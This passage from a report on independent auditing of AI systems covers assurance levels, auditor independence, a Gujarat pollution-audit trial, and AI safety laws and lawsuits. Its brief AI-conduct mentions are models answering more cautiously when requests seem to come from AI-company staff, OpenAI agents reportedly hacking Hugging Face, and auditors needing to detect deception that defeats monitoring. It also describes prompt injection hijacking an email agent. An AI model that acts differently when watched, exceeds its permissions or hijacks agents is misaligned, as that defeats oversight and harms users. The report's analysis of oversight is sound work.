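|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal information | One organisation or a small team that discloses conflicts of interest | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
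| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, records of decisions and computing power, and staff in several departments | Accredited organisations with varied income and waiting periods for staff who change sides | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inside of every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited organisations, paid by someone other than the audited company | Deception that defeats the monitoring, and tampered hardware |
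| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and visits at short notice | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Unknown methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Suppose the email vendor has a rule that it must run its 300-email test before releasing any version. At AAL-1, an auditor would read the rule and ask staff about it. At AAL-2, the auditor would choose some past releases, look for their test logs and repeat some of the tests. At AAL-3, monitoring would alert the auditor if the vendor released an untested version. At AAL-4, the auditor would also look for evidence that the vendor had forged the logs or was running a secret version on other machines.

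The lower levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they rated the best existing practice as AAL-1 and named METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report as one of the first examples. METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed resembled AAL-2 in its length and use of interviews. But the study addressed a single question, Anthropic could refuse requests for data, and METR had no access to the unreleased models.

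Some of the proposal's contributors would do this auditing or benefit from it. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, and two people who work for AIUC. This is a reason to look critically at the case for more auditing, but the levels are useful even to a reader who wants less, because under them an auditor must state what they took on trust.

### Why the top levels are out of reach

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors have to establish that the company has not left out anything important. This is very hard because small acts can have serious consequences and leave no record. An employee could disable a safety feature with one setting or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and finding no record of this would not prove that it didn't happen. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers and accounting for all of a company's computing power, so that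 a large secret training run would show up as a gap. Both would help more with large deceptions than with small acts like these.

The records that could settle such questions also contain the company's most valuable secrets. Arms-control negotiators face the same problem, since an inspector who learns enough to verify a weapon may also learn how to build one. One approach is to run tests inside protected hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

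The evidence also has to stay current. An auditor could install a data diode, a device that lets information out of a data centre but not in. It might continuously signal that the machines are still running an audited model, without revealing anything else. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

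Deeper access doesn't always make a test more realistic. A company's protections against abuse, and the model itself, may behave differently for an auditor whose account has special permissions. Krywko reports on an August 2026 study in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the requests appeared to come from employees of an AI company. Auditors working inside a company should therefore also run some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

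### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Even the lowest level would be expensive for a small company. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit, and Desai warns that prices smaller firms can't afford would leave gaps in the market. A large developer can afford $500,000 much more easily than the email vendor can. The vendor could reasonably rely on an audit of the model it rents and spend its own money on testing its filter and tools, as long as someone also tests the whole agent.

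More funding would not immediately produce enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people at specialised non-profits and government institutes work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, and METR between 21 and 50. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. By this standard, very few organisations could audit a large developer on their own.

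Brundage and colleagues suggest combining large accounting firms with technical specialists, and training academics to do part of the work. They also worry that auditors might avoid the most dangerous systems, because an auditor's fee is tiny compared with the damages a court could award. They want limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but not so much that nobody is liable for harm. If demand for audits grows faster than the supply of auditors, companies may get quick, superficial audits that have the same name as thorough ones.

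### When the audited company pays

The email vendor normally chooses and pays both its SOC 2 accountant and its ISO certification body. An auditor who reports serious problems may lose the vendor's business next year, and other vendors may prefer someone more lenient. Under some contracts, like OpenAI's with its outside evaluators, payment doesn't depend on the result. This removes only part of the pressure, because the evaluator may still hope for more work.

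Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor specializing in frontier AI would struggle to stay below such a limit because only a few companies develop the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, that auditors not also sell it advice, and that people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a company it audits.

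An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, still depends on the company's permission to see anything. Personal ties can also weaken independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks and come to see employees as friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so they would learn less if they were kept out of the building. Replacing individual auditors every year or two would be a better remedy, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

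Brundage and colleagues discuss audits funded by insurers, large customers, regulator-run funds or an industry levy instead of by the vendor. They find insurers promising because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But this incentive extends only to losses the policy covers. An insurer whose liability for the email agent stops at $10 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $20 million disaster from a $2 billion one. The paper doesn't recommend any of these models, because there is little evidence about which would work.

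### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed how auditors were selected and paid.

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so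 many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
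4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings at plants under both systems. The table shows approximately how many readings were within the legal limits:

| | According to the auditors | According to the re-checks | Difference |
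|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the usual system, 73% of auditors' readings for particles in the air fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

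Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one. The difference therefore can't simply be due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

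Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and the others a much weaker one.

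The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that tying pay to accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. They think the changes support one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable.

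### What carries over to AI

AI vendors choose and pay their auditors much as the plants did, so the auditors have a similar incentive to please the client. A group of email vendors could copy the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund. The fund would assign each vendor a laboratory at random, pay a fee that covers the work, and have another laboratory repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same stored version of the agent. If the first laboratory falsified ten results, the second would have about an 89% chance of re-checking at least one of them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest repeating audits to check auditors' work.

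With enough audits, outsiders could also look for clusters of results just below a limit. A single close result, such as Anthropic's 1.97 against its threshold of 2, is no sign of falsification. But if fifty vendors all reported attack success rates between 1.5% and 2% under a limit of 2%, outsiders would have reason to suspect their auditors.

Re-checks work less well when people disagree about what to measure. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant, and the auditors and engineers used the same equipment and procedures. Krywko reports that AI audits have no agreed standard. Two honest laboratories could write different attacks and find success rates of 2% and 60%. A second laboratory that only repeats the first one's attacks can expose invented results but not a weak test.

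Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Only a few specialist organisations may be able to test for biological risks, which would leave few auditors to choose from at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn how a client works, and longer assignments would suit AI companies.

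Finally, the Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that honest audits alone would change an AI company's behaviour if companies that do badly in them face no consequences. The Belfer Center's finding that companies rarely documented a response to outside evaluations is consistent with this.

### Accrediting the auditors

Accreditation means that a recognised body has confirmed that an auditor is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise auditors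 of listed companies. The new body would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make it harder for either industry to control it.

In September 2026, AI companies promised the White House they would use independent assessors. Desai argues that their accord leaves a serious gap because it doesn't define who qualifies. One company could hire a demanding evaluator while another hired the firm that designed its controls, and both would keep their promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of assessors' work. Desai also sees accreditation, where appropriate, as another way to verify competence and impartiality.

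Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. A rule requiring accredited assessors would bring Schellman customers and could exclude competitors. The gap in the accord is still a real problem, but Desai's commercial interest is a reason to examine who would write the qualifications and which organisations could meet them.

Accreditation shows that an auditor is able to do the work, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show whether they did it. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had degrees and certificates and could serve a client only for a limited time, yet about 29% of their readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance. Accreditation would be much more useful if the accrediting body also repeated some of the auditors' tests and could suspend auditors whose results it failed to reproduce.

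The criteria could also reward the wrong skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, assurance professionals understand governance and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. An accrediting body dominated by accountants might approve a firm that documents its work perfectly but can't write a good prompt injection. The body could guard against this by giving each applicant a version of the email agent with known weaknesses and counting how many the applicant finds.

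## Laws, pledges and lawsuits over safety claims

US advertising law requires the email vendor to have evidence before it advertises that its agent "blocks prompt injection", and a regulator can demand to see that evidence. The vendor doesn't need an auditor's approval to make the claim. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest AI developers to publish certain information or run certain tests, regardless of what they advertise. American developers' recent promises to accept government testing and outside auditors are voluntary.

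### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. The FTC therefore has to prove only that the company lacked adequate grounds for the claim, not that the claim is false. Evidence gathered later doesn't meet the requirement, though the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

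If an advertisement cites specific evidence, as in "tests show that we stop 99% of attacks", the company must have at least that evidence. For other claims, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the benefits if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. A false claim about the email agent could expose customers' bank details, and testing is fairly cheap. Nasr and colleagues showed that testing against a fixed list of attacks can be very misleading, so experts might well expect the vendor to have tried attacks designed for its own filter.

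The FTC interprets a claim as reasonable customers would. If they could read it two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The email vendor's engineers may use "blocks" to mean "usually stops", but that won't protect the vendor if customers reasonably take it to mean "always stops". Vague praise, such as "the inbox you'll love", needs no evidence.

The rule doesn't require the vendor to publish its evidence or have anyone check it. A first case usually ends in an order to change the advertising rather than a fine, but breaking that order can bring a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. Many state consumer protection laws allow fines for a first offence.

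### Pieces Technologies: one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that gives medical staff summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model makes up. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the claim and announced a settlement in September 2024.

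The company calculated the rate using metrics it had developed itself. Paxton's office alleged that the metrics were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The settlement doesn't set out the underlying data. To support a rate below one in 100,000 by counting alone, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe hallucinations, or about 474,000 if they found one. The result would also depend on which errors the company classed as severe.

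Pieces paid no fine. For five years, whenever it advertises such a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also warn customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know about. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its rate accurately. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the dispute.

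Such a duty would have helped readers of AWS's "99% accuracy" claim, but AWS is under no similar agreement.

### Workado and Evolv

Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised 98% accuracy and said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the company had relied on a model trained to classify only academic writing. According to the complaint, independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

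Even if the 98% figure was right for academic papers, most customers would have wanted to check other kinds of text. The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. It paid no fine and settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

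Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, advertised that they detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. The complaint also alleged that the false-alarm rate reached 50% when staff raised the sensitivity. The email vendor's filter has a similar trade-off, since it could catch every attack by withholding every email.

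The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and said the case concerned its past marketing, not the effectiveness of its technology.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. The states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical. Iowa's attorney general said that suing separately lets each state use its own consumer fraud law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

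The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI knew of such risks. They also allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, partly through its age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Some states point out that users can easily get round the safeguards. The states also cite the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa has brought a separate charge over how the company tests its agents.

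OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many competing products lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect" (full statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said it works with outside experts who review its policies and its models' behaviour (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states still have to prove their allegations in court.

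These cases are harder to assess than the one against Pieces because "safe" is much less precise than "one in 100,000". The courts will have to decide what OpenAI promised in its statements. If it promised only that ChatGPT had safeguards, harm to some users wouldn't make those statements false. The states would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI knew of a specific danger to teenagers and didn't mention it when telling parents that the product was suitable for teenagers.

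*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants fines of $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the basic fines alone would total $1 billion. Although the case is about past statements, Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.

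Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. Texas followed on 23 October with a suit that also alleges deceptive safety marketing (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Paxton, who settled with Pieces, brought the Texas suit. Elon Musk, whose companies compete with OpenAI, is backing Paxton's campaign for the US Senate (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans. These facts may help explain who sued and when, but they have no bearing on whether OpenAI's claims were accurate.

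### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) describes the demands, based on what an unnamed person familiar with the investigation told Axios. The FTC sent them on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. With both, the FTC could check what each company knew when it made a claim. For example, it could compare Anthropic's public statements about its biological safeguards with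 records from the eleven months when its contractors' traffic bypassed those safeguards.

Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is chiefly concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning roughly that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such a developer must:

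- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them, protects its models' weights and uses outside evaluators;
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company; and
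- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law doesn't set a minimum standard of safety or require an outside evaluation. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. But once a developer publishes a framework, it has to follow it, which makes its promises enforceable.

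SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that overlooked a gap in its safeguards might therefore avoid a penalty if it had good grounds for its claim.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

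### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and both laws require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

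### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

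Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and release a model only if its risks stay within those limits. They send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, with its test results. Customers see much less than the regulator, because companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive details.

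The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if it can show that its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the code, or if it has searched early and properly but found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

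### A law that requires security audits

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, require annual cybersecurity audits of businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant security risk. The largest businesses must certify completion of their first audit by April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. The auditor must be qualified and independent but may be an employee of the business.

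This law could apply to the email vendor if it handles enough Californians' data, even though it rents its model and earns far less than $500 million. The audit would cover areas such as logins, encryption and staff training. It wouldn't have to test the vendor's filter against prompt injection, so the vendor could complete the audit without learning whether the filter works.

### Government testing before release

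President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the government their most advanced models for a security review of up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. The White House stressed that it wasn't overseeing all new models and said that doing so would harm free speech and innovation.

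The order concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that outsiders can't find out where the threshold lies or whether the government applies it consistently. Hickok adds that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

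The government could address the security concern and still publish the kinds of tests it ran, the version it tested and whether the developer fixed any problems. The framework Marcus described remains unpublished, except for the records Protect Democracy obtained. Even a favourable result would be little evidence that the email agent is safe, because a review of whether a model can attack other systems doesn't show whether a stranger could use an invoice to take control of the agent.

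The order creates no licensing requirement and states no penalty for refusing a review. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the voluntary approach but worries that the NSA director's discretion could let the government use reviews against companies it is in conflict with, and gives Anthropic as an example. A developer might therefore agree to a review because it fears the consequences of refusing.

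### The White House accord

SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with the White House in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering making it legally binding.

The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published these deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

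| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put its own minimum standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

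The companies have agreed to hire auditors but set no date for finishing the audits. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit that starts in the summer. The list also doesn't specify which models or safeguards the auditor must examine, what access the company must give, or whether anyone outside will see the results. As Desai pointed out, the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR would be enough.

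The companies will also write their own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that two companies had met theirs even if one company's were much weaker.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding". But a company could still face an ordinary deception case if it advertised an independent audit it never had. The FTC has long brought such cases over broken privacy promises.

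### What a vendor has to prove

The main routes differ in what they require and who sees the evidence:

| Route | What the vendor must show | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation rule | A reasonable basis for each factual claim before publishing it | The FTC, on demand | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 per violation of it |
| State consumer protection laws | That it did not mislead customers | The attorney general and the courts | Varies; Arkansas is seeking $10,000 or more per violation |
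| SB 53 | That it published a safety framework and followed it | The public and state officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The public and the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | That it tested for systemic risks and kept them acceptable | Mainly the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
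| June executive order | Nothing, unless it volunteers for a review | Government agencies, in secret | None stated |
| White House accord | That it has an auditor, a safety team and internal standards | The White House | None stated |

The substantiation rule covers the widest range of claims, including ones about prompt injection, but the FTC can investigate only a few companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act produce public documents even when no one has complained, but these cover only the largest developers and mostly catastrophic risks. The EU code comes closest to requiring independent evidence that a model is acceptably safe, though customers may see only a summary of that evidence.

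The email vendor is too small for most of these rules, but the substantiation rule still applies to it. A buyer can therefore ask for the evidence the vendor held when it first advertised that its agent "blocks prompt injection". The vendor doesn't have to share it, but if it refuses, the buyer can make disclosure a condition of the sale.

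## How disclosing evidence affects credibility

The email vendor can legally keep its test records private, so a buyer must decide how to interpret its silence. In separate papers from 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers can easily prove how good their products are, buyers should treat silence as bad news. Experiments suggest that people are less suspicious of silence than that, which gives vendors less reason to publish.

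### Why silence should count against a vendor

Suppose many vendors sell email agents whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor knows its agent's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers can't see the quality directly, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If vendors' products were worth between 0 and 100, spread evenly, and every vendor stayed silent, buyers would pay each of them the average, 50. Every vendor above 50 would then earn more by publishing its evidence. Once they had published, the remaining vendors would average only 25, so those between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the very worst vendor had no reason to publish.

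Now suppose that publishing costs 10, because the vendor has to prepare its records and answer questions about them. If all vendors below some quality t stay silent, they average t/2, and buyers pay them that much. A vendor of quality t earns the same either way when

t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20

Vendors of quality below 20 therefore stay silent, and buyers value them at 10. A vendor of quality 30 earns 20 after costs by publishing, more than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A vendor of quality 15 would earn only 5 by publishing, so it stays silent. Buyers still take silence as a sign of low quality, but they can no longer distinguish a vendor of quality 19 from one of quality 1.

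The result becomes much weaker under more realistic assumptions:

| Situation | Who stays silent | What a careful buyer pays a silent vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is free | Almost nobody | About 0 |
| Proof costs 10 | Vendors below 20 | 10 |
| Proof costs 10, and half the buyers ignore silence | Vendors below 47 | 23 |
| Proof is free, but confidentiality binds half the vendors | Those vendors, and others below 41 | 41 |
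| Nobody can check a claim | Silence makes no difference | 50 |

In the third row, the inattentive buyers assume that a silent vendor is average and pay 50. A silent vendor's average price is then halfway between 50 and t/2. Setting this equal to t − 10 gives t ≈ 47, so more than twice as many vendors can now profit by hiding their results.

Confidentiality has a larger effect on the price. Suppose half the vendors, good and bad alike, can't publish because of contracts or security rules. These vendors average 50, and the bad vendors that choose silence hide among them. The average quality of all silent vendors is

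(50 + t/100 × t/2) / (1 + t/100)

Publishing is free here, so t must equal this average, about 41. A vendor of quality 5 can therefore sell for about 41 by claiming that its evidence is confidential. Buyers could avoid overpaying if an outside evaluator confirmed which vendors had confidential evidence and whether it was favourable.

When nobody can check a claim, even the worst vendor can claim the highest quality, so careful buyers ignore all such claims. Good vendors lose the most because they have real evidence but can't use it to charge more. The FTC's substantiation rule helps them a little by making it riskier for others to invent results.

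### How people respond to silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game. One player could reveal or withhold private information, and another had to act on what they learned. Players revealed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts. But many of the receiving players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

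The players who withheld information were, on average, right about how others would react, and how much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected. An email vendor that expects buyers to overlook a missing test has the same reason to stay silent. Its buyers also get little feedback that might make them more suspicious, because they may never find out that an attack succeeded.

A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose information. Staufer and colleagues did something similar by writing "none found" where an agent's safety information was missing. Buyers could do this too by sending every vendor the same questions and comparing their answers.

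*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) tests disclosure in a simulated market where participants could delegate a decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many systems were low quality and how much participants learned about the systems, then compared participants' choices with those of a perfectly rational buyer. Hidden differences in quality discouraged people from using AI, but even partial disclosure could improve their decisions. The email vendor could therefore help buyers by publishing its main results, even if it keeps the attack emails private.

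### Labels and stated trust

Few customers will read test records, so a label or certificate may be the only evidence they notice. Most studies of labels rely on people's own reports of how much they trust a system, which may not match how they act.

Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Participants rated their trust in an AI system from 0 to 100, learned about a certification label, and then rated the same system again as if it had the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations. The survey had no control group, and people who rate the same system twice may guess that the label is supposed to make a difference.

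The researchers also interviewed 12 people, who wanted the body awarding the label to have no financial ties to the company. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two said the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), another interview study, people had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves, and labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular option.

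De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments that compared separate groups of people, which is a stronger design. Participants read about fictional AI systems, such as one that evaluates job applications, and gave ratings on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label:

| Experiment and label | Participants in experiment | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
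|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2, simple label | 232 | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2, label listing its principles | 232 | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3, label listing its principles | 846 | +0.77 | +0.55 |

The third experiment's figures are for low-stakes uses, but the effects for high-stakes uses were not significantly different. This experiment gives the best estimate of the effect's size because it had the most participants and aimed for a representative British sample. The other two recruited people through social media and direct messages.

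In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, which resembles the suspicion that Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts. However, the researchers had told participants that the second system had no certification label. Real vendors rarely tell buyers that a label is missing, so buyers would have to notice this themselves.

A label can also improve people's general attitudes without changing how they judge a particular case. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that described AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios.

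### Does a proof change what people do?

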